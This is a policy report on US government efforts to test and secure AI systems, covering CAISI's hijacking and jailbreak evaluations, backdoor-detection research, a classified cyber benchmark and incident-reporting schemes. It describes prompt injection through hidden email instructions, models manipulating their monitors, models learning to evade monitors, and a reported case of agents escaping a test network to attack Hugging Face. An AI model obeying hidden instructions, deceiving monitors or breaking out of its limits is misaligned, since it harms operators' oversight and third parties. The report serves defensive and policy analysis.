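An AI agent that acts for an employee may use her account, and the mail server then cannot tell the agent from the employee. The Australian-led guide advises operators to give every agent its own identity, but companies also need a common method of identifying agents so that one firm's agent can deal safely with another's.

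The initiative began by collecting comments. CAISI took comments on securing agents until 9 March 2026, and NIST took them on a paper about agents' identity until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to take part early because the resulting standards might later influence government purchasing and the supervision of regulated firms. If so, banks could find a voluntary standard hard to ignore even without a new law.

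### Methods of testing

Besides CAISI's evaluations of particular models, NIST has been developing ways to measure AI systems in general. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it launched a testbed in July 2026 that uses sequestered data, which NIST keeps secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The testbed measures performance rather than resistance to attack.

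A test of resistance is harder to design because attackers adapt. If a filter stops all of a thousand known hidden instructions, the next attacker will try something that was not in the test. The filter's score therefore gives only a rough idea of how well it would stop a new attack.

### Research on attacks and defences

Research agencies that fund outside teams have the longest-running government programmes on these problems. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to develop defences against broad classes of attack, including attacks nobody had tried yet. By the end of 2021, GARD's teams had released a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and more than a thousand photographs of printed patches designed to cause errors in image-recognition models. Researchers could use these to compare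 defences under the same conditions. GARD did not produce a general defence, and its results predate the AI agents that officials now worry about.

IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in finished models. Each team received a set of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and built a detector, which NIST then tested on models the team had not seen. Some detectors looked for unusual patterns in the weights. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that would push many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. Several teams did well in the early rounds, which is encouraging for customers who download a ready-made model and cannot inspect its training data. But those rounds used models much smaller than today's, with backdoors planted by the organisers, and an attacker would presumably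 try to design backdoors that these methods miss.

The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023. The centre studies the weaknesses of AI systems and the risks they pose to national security. Its early partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate.

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), dates from 2025 and concentrates on attack. DARPA wants to build a red team that can test AI in military equipment, such as autonomous vehicles and drones, under realistic conditions. An altered image that fools a model on a researcher's computer may fail when the camera is moving, the light is poor and other sensors are checking the result. Commanders need to know which attacks still work in the field,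 and they cannot learn this from laboratory experiments alone.

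## Who tests AI models for the US government

SABER's testers try to break AI systems, while most officials who test commercial models check whether a model could break into other people's systems. People call both security testing, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a web browser and writing code that exploits it. A resistance test measures how well the model withstands attacks, such as an instruction hidden in an email. A model that could empty a bank's accounts may be very hard to hijack, while a weak model that follows every hidden instruction poses little danger to the bank until the bank gives it access to email.

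### Capability tests and resistance tests

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published test results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scored how far it got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained full control of the target, which the American models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten tries. These tests measured how well Kimi K3 can attack other systems, not how well it resists attacks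 on itself, such as an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet that tells it to leak the spreadsheet.

CAISI summarizes capability results with a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it has an even chance when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI converts abilities to points, with every 200 extra points roughly tripling the odds of success. In spring 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260 points and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

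This works because the exam stays the same whoever sits it. Resistance tests lack that advantage, since attackers adapt.

CAISI also uses different versions of the same model for the two kinds of test. When it measures capability, it uses versions of American models with the developer's outer safeguards switched off, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. It leaves the safeguards on when it measures resistance, so that it tests the version the public gets.

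Jailbreak tests are a mixture, because the tester attacks the model but the likely victims of a successful jailbreak are other people.

### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later made it the government's main contact for industry on testing commercial AI, joint research and best practices. No statute gives it these jobs, so a later secretary could take them away.

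In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's instructions. The agreements let it test models before and after release and do research with the companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many of the evaluations tested resistance to adversarial attack.

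Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A nuclear specialist from the Energy Department might recognize a dangerous answer that a software engineer would think harmless.

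NIST has announced that CAISI has a separate agreement with GSA to help evaluate AI that agencies may buy through USAi, a GSA platform. Tests of how well models resist attack could have a more direct effect here than elsewhere, because an agency could decline to buy a model that obeys hidden instructions.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The ban must have been short or partial, because the Kimi K3 results and another assessment of a Chinese model are dated July.

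CAISI has about $15 million this year, some of it from a loan. Transformer nonetheless describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But developers and other agencies have no legal duty to listen to them.

### What CAISI has found about resistance

CAISI's best-known results on resistance to attack come from its September 2025 study of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tasks. Some of these sets were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

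CAISI tested hijacking by giving AI agents ordinary tasks and exposing them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked. If the American agents followed 1% of the malicious instructions, DeepSeek's would follow about 12%, but if the American rate were 5%, DeepSeek's would be about 60%.

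When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Some of the difference CAISI found between DeepSeek's models and their US rivals could come from filters around the US models. CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' online services, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That can be true only of models with published weights, which GPT-5 and Opus 4 do not have. An online service may have filters that a downloaded copy lacks. The result is still relevant to a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights, but less so to one that uses DeepSeek's service.

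Lutnick presented the study as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department both promotes American AI and evaluates it against Chinese AI, so the study's method deserves close examination. But the gaps on hijacking and jailbreaks are so wide that a modest bias in the set-up would probably not explain them.

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that covered only the model's capabilities and cost. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The evaluation did not cover whether the model still obeyed hidden instructions.

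The newest detailed results on resistance appear to be in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model. In CAISI's private hijacking test, HijackEval, an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide attacks in this material and check whether the agent carries out any part of the attacker's task.

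To test GLM-5.2, the evaluators used 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious tasks and three hiding places (an email, a calendar event and a document). They first ran the attacks on practice scenarios to find the one that worked best for each combination of model, task and hiding place, then measured how often it succeeded in new scenarios. This is more realistic than averaging over all 31 attacks, because a real attacker would also practise first and would never use most of them.

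None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that generates attacks for a particular model, tests them and searches for better ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. CAISI ran this search five times but used only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks.

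GLM-5.2 would have looked immune without the automated search. After earlier experiments, CAISI had recommended adapting hijacking tests to each system and measuring success over repeated attempts. If a hidden instruction works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attacker who sends twenty emails, each with a 5 percent chance of working, therefore has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

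CAISI also tried 30 plainly malicious hacking requests on GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks and had no openly malicious wording.

GLM-5.2's weights are public, so anyone who runs a copy can remove its refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore does little to protect other people. Resistance to hijacking is more likely to last, because the person running the model wants to keep it.

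The GLM-5.2 results are also some evidence of CAISI's independence, since its staff reported that a Chinese model had done fairly well.

### The classified benchmark

Trump gave most of the work on the new federal testing scheme to agencies other than CAISI, although CAISI was the obvious candidate to run it. Section 3 of Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

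| Task | Responsible | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified benchmark | Treasury secretary; defense secretary, through the NSA's director; homeland security secretary, through CISA's director | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; president's science adviser; commerce secretary, through NIST's director |
| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | NSA's director | National Cyber Director; science adviser; CISA's director; other Defense Department officials |
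| Design the voluntary framework | The same three secretaries | The same officials as for the benchmark |

NIST therefore has input on how the government measures models, but the order does not list it among those the NSA's director consults when making the determination. The order does not mention CAISI.

The order is not entirely clear about what the director determines. The benchmark is supposed to help find the threshold at which a model "should be designated" a covered frontier model, and the next sentence gives him "such a determination". Read literally, this means he sets the threshold. Horizon takes it to mean that he decides which models have crossed the threshold. That reading is more practical, since somebody has to make that decision and the order names nobody else, though he may well do both.

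A developer that volunteers a covered frontier model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to any "trusted partners", whom officials can help choose. These partners might include a bank or a power company that would use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals could. The government's period of access ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

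The benchmark measures how well a model can hack. Whether the model can itself be hijacked, for example by instructions in a stranger's email, doesn't affect whether it crosses the threshold. Section 3 bears on attacks against AI mainly through its conditions on access, which require the government to protect the models it receives against break-ins, disloyal insiders and misuse of the developer's intellectual property. These protections matter because an unreleased model with its safeguards removed would be an attractive target for theft.

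Secrecy keeps the benchmark's answers out of training data, as with NIST's sequestered test data. It also keeps foreign intelligence services from learning which abilities worry the NSA. But a developer that disputes a result may not be able to find out why its model crossed the threshold, because the order lets officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments from several researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who found gaps in the scheme. Rosen notes that the order does not specify which factors should determine the threshold or how much of this the public will learn. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that a company keeps for its own use, since the most capable ones often run inside the company long before release. Theo Bearman points out that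 the benchmark covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons, and has no apparent role for outside evaluators. He also argues for giving evaluators more time, because those who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the periods they were given.

O'Brien's point matters most for model theft. A spy would want a company's best model, but the order's timetable for access depends on a planned release to partners, so a company with no such plan has little reason to start the process.

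### How officials have carried it out

The scheme was at least partly in operation by late August. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many models officials have tested or whether any have crossed the threshold.

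The wish for access to "all" models goes well beyond section 3, which lets developers decide whether to approach the government. The NSA can already download open-weight models, but it needs the developer's consent for unreleased ones. There is a reasonable case for wide access, since a tester who sees only the models that developers volunteer may miss a dangerous one, and comparing many models helps to set a threshold. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a developer might suspect that it wants a capable hacking model for its own operations. The order requires protections on how the government uses a model, though a developer would find it hard to check compliance on a classified network.

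Test results have not always driven the government's decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and on Fable, another of its models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical findings. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

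The White House may change the arrangement. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its new task force, said in October that the group is considering how the government could independently check companies' safety claims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed outside auditors who would report to a company's board, and officials who could verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He did not say whether CAISI or the NSA would do the verifying.

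### An intelligence home or a civilian one

DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026), written six days after the order was signed, suggests that CISA and NIST would once have featured much more prominently in such an order. The law firm warns that the shift away from them could affect agencies' resources and expertise over time. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, and OpenAI has publicly pressed for CAISI to have a more central role, Horizon reports.

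The argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows things civilian testers don't. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a certain type of router. A civilian tester may record this as one more success on a list of routine tasks. An NSA analyst may know that the router protects a military base, or that a foreign intelligence service has spent two years looking for such a flaw. The model gets the same score either way, but only the analyst can judge how dangerous the result is.

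The NSA also has many cyber specialists and secure facilities. A test of an advanced model may produce a working attack on equipment still in use, and somebody has to keep it secret until the owners can fix the flaw.

Secure facilities are the weaker part of this argument, because CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing, other agencies' experts can join its evaluations, and the NSA's AI Security Center works with it on evaluations. Secret knowledge is harder to share. The NSA could tell CAISI which tasks to include in a test, but explaining why might reveal how the NSA learned that they mattered.

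Supporters of putting the evaluator in a civilian agency can reply that it can't do its job without developers' trust, because the scheme is voluntary and a company that distrusts the NSA can stay out. Companies' foreign customers may also dislike the idea that an American spy agency examined the product first. This gives OpenAI a commercial interest in the question, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

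A civilian body can also publish its findings, whereas classified findings help only people with clearances. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives the number of attacks, how CAISI chose them and the limits of the comparison, so an outside researcher can criticise it and a hospital can use it to choose a model. NIST also has the advantage of expertise in measurement. The DeepSeek study shows how easily a difference in set-up can affect a comparison, and an agency that is expert in hacking is not necessarily expert in designing a fair test.

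CAISI's recent history weakens the case for it. It could not publish when the administration told it not to, and one director lost his job after four days, so it is not well protected from politics. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may mean CAISI found less, but companies choose what to include in these documents, and some of CAISI's findings may be secret.

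The Energy Department's laboratories could also test AI models. They have classified facilities and a large scientific staff. In mid-2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named the department as one place that could assess whether AI helps people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, arguing that the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety.

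The best way to divide testing between the NSA and CAISI probably depends on the kind of test. Setting a threshold for dangerous hacking ability requires secret intelligence, so the NSA is a sensible choice for that. Tests of how well a model resists attack matter most to the hospitals, companies and agencies that will connect it to their email, and they can use only results they are allowed to read. Section 3 leaves CAISI free to continue this testing, but a developer with few engineers to spare may work with the NSA and turn CAISI down.

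### The bills on CAISI

Three bills would give CAISI a basis in statute. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| | H.R. 9363 | H.R. 8516 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced in 2026 | 18 June | 27 April | 26 February |
| Status | House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June | Referred to House committees | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
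| Attacks on AI that it mentions | Seven kinds, including prompt injection, model extraction and tampering | "Adversarial attacks" in general | Data poisoning and cyberattacks on AI |
| Money for the centre | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | No sum in the section on the centre |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Six years after enactment | None for the centre |

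H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest, though AIP's bill tracker for scientists, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), shows no action since the committee's vote. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), drafted for that vote, would give the centre a legal duty to evaluate and improve defences against the same seven threats that the Defense Department's AI security policy must cover under section 1512. The centre could also make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations, and hire up to 15 technical experts at higher pay than federal rules normally allow.

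The bill would partly address the complaint that officials leave CAISI out. The White House would have to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would let CAISI take part in discussions of the threshold, but the NSA's director would still make the decision.

The bill would allow, but not require, the director to publish evaluations. The director would need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had provided. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models, so it doesn't need their developers' consent to publish what it finds. The public would therefore probably keep learning more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

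The bill is inconsistent in two places. It calls the new body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but its amendment to the law's table of contents uses "Standards" instead of "Security". It also authorises funding through September 2032, although the centre would expire in 2031 if the bill became law this year.

H.R. 8516, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), is a much larger package that also deals with deepfakes, education and small businesses. Its section on CAISI focuses on measurement, including research into how well AI systems withstand "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". Most of the activities are optional. The bill would let staff and outside researchers report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously, which might help if officials pressed the centre to alter a result but would do less if they ordered it not to publish.

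The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would give the most practical help to people who run AI systems. CAISI would publish tools against data poisoning and, with CISA, a toolkit for responding to incidents. It would also build "blue-teaming" capabilities, in which its specialists examine an organisation's AI system for weaknesses and suggest repairs. NIST and the Energy Department would run testbeds together, using classified ones at the national laboratories if necessary. If Congress also passed the intelligence bill that restores the NSA's testbed, a developer could volunteer the same model to both programmes.

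One clause in S. 3952 would allow only the centre and the company to see material that the company had given voluntarily and marked as confidential. A developer might share more on those terms. But experts from other agencies now take part in CAISI's evaluations, and on a strict reading they could no longer see the confidential material that the tests depend on.

None of the bills would give CAISI power to enforce its findings. H.R. 9363 and H.R. 8516 would bar federal and state agencies from using information a developer shares with CAISI to regulate that developer. House members tried to add more money to H.R. 9363, but a procedural rule kept the amount at $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license the auditors that frontier developers would be required to hire. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori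 Trahan had not introduced the draft by July, when Transformer wrote that it had almost no chance in this Congress.

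## Reporting attacks and sharing information about them

Testing before release finds some of a model's weaknesses, and customers, researchers and attackers find others later. If a hospital's AI system is attacked, other hospitals can learn from the attack only if they hear about it. The US government has several channels for sharing this information, some open and some only planned, and nearly all are voluntary. The best known is the clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026, but it mostly deals with a different problem.

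### Vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. An incident is an event that does harm or breaks through a safeguard, and a near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident. For example, a hospital's AI assistant has a vulnerability if it obeys instructions hidden in emails. If an outsider exploits this weakness to obtain patients' letters, that is an incident. If an employee happens to spot the hidden instruction and deletes the email before the assistant reads it, that is a near miss.

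The developer and its other customers need to hear about the vulnerability, while the patients and the police need to hear about the incident. People can learn from a near miss without anyone having been hurt, but the hospital has little reason to report one that no outsider would notice.

For ordinary software, the government supports two public lists of vulnerabilities. CISA sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities, and NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database. A hospital can look up a product, see which versions have a flaw and check whether it has installed the fix. It can do the same for the software around a model, such as MCP Inspector.

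A vulnerability catalogue works much less well for the model itself. A hidden instruction may succeed once in twenty attempts, so there is no clear line between a vulnerable model and a safe one, and often there is no patch to list. The developer may change an online model overnight, and a hospital that uses it then cannot tell whether last month's entry still applies. The same instruction may also work on models that ten companies trained separately, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as one vulnerability or ten.

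Senator Warner anticipated some of this in his 2024 bill, S. 4230. According to the U.S. Senate text, the bill would have made NIST and CISA adapt the two lists to AI "to the greatest extent practicable", identify the features of AI vulnerabilities that make the lists unsuitable, and find another way to handle those cases. Warner repeated these instructions in a 2026 draft, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would also make NIST plan a reform of its whole database, because AI tools now find so many flaws in ordinary software.

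### CISA's playbook for AI companies

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, CISA opened a channel for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. It is part of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies, other agencies and foreign partners. The collaborative's playbook explains how members can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which protections apply to that information, and how CISA will use it (CISA, 2025).

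A company reports an AI incident or vulnerability by working through a checklist and sending an email. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) lists the main items: a description of the incident or vulnerability, how the company detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. About 150 specialists helped write the CISA playbook, and they rehearsed their responses to AI security breaches in two tabletop exercises.

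The exercises may have mattered more than the checklist. Participants said the playbook came out of three and a half years of building enough trust to share confidential information, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025). Much of that trust was presumably personal, and CISA's director and other senior officials left within a week of the playbook's release. Republican leaders in the Senate had also called for abolishing the agency. CISA survived, but there seem to be no published figures on how many AI companies have sent it reports.

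### The AI information-sharing centre

The banking, hospital and water industries each have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where members warn each other about attacks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended creating one for AI security under the Department of Homeland Security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector.

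The centre does not appear to exist yet, and no opening seems to have been announced. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that officials and companies were still discussing what it would need. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that he wanted to avoid duplicating what private bodies already do. He told CyberScoop and other outlets that he could not give a timeline.

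A private organisation at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida has used the same name, AI-ISAC, since October 2025. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025), advertised a seminar with two former Homeland Security officials but did not indicate that the department runs the organisation.

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the centres that companies already belong to rather than creating a new one. The argument has some merit, since a bank whose chatbot is attacked already knows whom to call. But a bank, a hospital and a power company may all rent the same model. If somebody attacks all three with the same hidden instruction, each industry's centre may see one odd event and miss the pattern.

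### The Treasury-led clearinghouse

Trump's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it together. Companies that join do not have to report anything, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

The White House launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse because AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. A senior official said that it should keep people from duplicating work on the same flaws and check that reported flaws are real, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Engineers from industry and government would then decide which to fix first. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to collect the reports, validate them and remove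 duplicates. Reports that meet the rules for coordinated disclosure become cases on VINCE, the platform that CISA already used for such disclosures, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Under those rules, the vendor normally gets time to prepare a fix before the public hears of the flaw.

Two banks might use AI tools to check the same free payment software, which a few volunteers maintain. If each tool reported three hundred possible flaws, the volunteers would get six hundred reports, many of them false alarms or duplicates. Gold Eagle could instead send them a single list of real flaws.

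The flaws that AI finds in this example are in ordinary software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the clearinghouse's subject as "AI-discovered software vulnerabilities". A bug in the server program that runs a model could pass through Gold Eagle like any other bug. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions fits the process badly because no patch removes it. The published descriptions don't expressly bar reports of this kind, but they also don't explain what the engineers would do with them.

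The launch of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is a poor reason to drop the Action Plan's proposed AI information-sharing centre. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrote that the clearinghouse mirrors that proposal, and both do bring companies and agencies together by agreement. But the Action Plan also warned that operators who adopt AI expose their AI systems to attack, and Gold Eagle does little to address that risk.

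Gold Eagle has had a mixed reception even as a tool for ordinary software. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at the launch the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because a list of unrepaired flaws in power companies' software would be very useful to a foreign spy. In August, Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help somewhat in deciding what to patch first.

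### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' rules. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. National Law Review sets out the practices by stage.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and management | Give agents as little access as possible; be able to stop them quickly; hold drills |
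| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, the software around it and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting damage and shutting down | Save the model's weights and its rejected actions; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
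| Report | 8. Telling affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Give timelines and transcripts to the security staff of affected companies |

The agencies aim to prevent what they call an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a developer might tell an agent to speed up a program inside a closed test network. If the agent finds a badly configured gateway and uses it to borrow a faster computer outside the network, that is a control incident. If an engineer sees that the agent has found the gateway and closes it before the agent uses it, that is a near-miss.

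A conventional cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system, whereas a control incident is one in which the AI system causes the trouble. Some events are both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's server.

The agencies define an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take, which excludes most of the attacks described so far. An assistant that forwards invoices because of white text in an email is following a thief's instruction. A model with a backdoor is also following an instruction, because whoever planted the trigger decided in advance what the model would do. Both are still cybersecurity incidents, and the company can report them as such.

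Prompt injections and control incidents should be separated because they require different responses. After a prompt injection, the operator needs to filter the mail or restrict what the assistant can reach. After a control incident, the developer needs to find out why the agent went beyond its task without an attacker causing it to. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that standard incident frameworks work poorly for AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe, and that an operator who can't judge how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary.

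The distinction may be hard to apply in the first few days, when a company knows only that an agent's account sent out files. The agencies advise keeping records of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which should help, but an attacker could hide an instruction so well that investigators blame the agent. Some cases are also mixed. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction that only tells the agent to fetch a document, and the agent might decide on its own to break into a server to get it.

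The agencies do not use the terms consistently either. In its own announcement, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent". Forwarding invoices to a thief is outside the user's intent, so someone who read only the announcement would report it as a control incident. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies, uses "AI incident" for both deliberate attacks, such as poisoning, and accidental failures. Anyone comparing incident counts from different bodies will need to check what each one counted.

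The practices' advice on monitoring also covers attacks on AI. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and the agencies warn that the monitored model's output may contain text designed to manipulate the monitor, which is prompt injection with an agent as the attacker. The agencies also advise investigators to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family, presumably because related models may miss the same things.

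The agencies also want developers to design a way of recovering from incidents during training that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time. If a developer simply penalises a model each time a monitor catches it escaping, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than to stop escaping.

A company should first meet any legal duty to tell CISA or the police. It can then send a voluntary report to the NIST and NSA centres. That report should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, because the centres most need this information and a description of the damaged systems would not include it.

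### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agencies could draw on a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Under the October definition, this was a control incident for OpenAI because the agents exceeded the limits of their test without anyone directing them to.

The break-in gave Hugging Face's security staff much the same work as one by a human intruder. Hugging Face could report it through the usual channels but could not explain why the agents had broken in. OpenAI had the records that might show why, and it could identify the controls that had failed. CISA's playbook might have covered a report from OpenAI, though its checklist focuses on which AI systems and users an incident affected. The practices published in October cover the information OpenAI could provide much more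 directly.

### Warner's proposed incident database

Warner has twice proposed a single public database of AI security and safety incidents. NIST would have a year to set it up and would run it in coordination with CISA. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could report confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would give each incident one identifier, label it as a security or a safety incident, and withhold the names of those affected unless they agreed to publication.

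| | S. 4230 (2024) | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An event that "increases" certain risks | An event that "materially increases" them, with examples from NIST |
| Weaknesses named | Poisoning, evasion, privacy-based attacks, abuse attacks | Adds model theft and extraction, attacks on a model's safety mechanisms, and NIST's taxonomy; drops "abuse attacks" |
| Public-records requests | No exemption for reports | Reports exempt |
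| Before NIST publishes a safety incident | No duty to consult the developer | NIST must consult the developer |

The word "materially" fixes a defect in the 2024 wording. Under that wording, someone who posted a new jailbreak online had arguably caused a security incident, because the post increased other people's ability to manipulate the model. NIST could have received thousands of reports of such posts. The exemption from public-records requests should encourage companies to report, since journalists and competitors could not use those requests to obtain the reports. The duty to consult the developer may slow publication, though the developer could not veto it.

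The database would probably list the Hugging Face intrusion as a safety incident, because the agents endangered another company's property and no outsider had manipulated them. It would list the theft of patients' letters through a hidden instruction as a security incident. A company could report an event before knowing which kind it was, and NIST could classify it later. This is an advantage over the October approach, in which the company has to work out the cause before it knows whether it has had a control incident.

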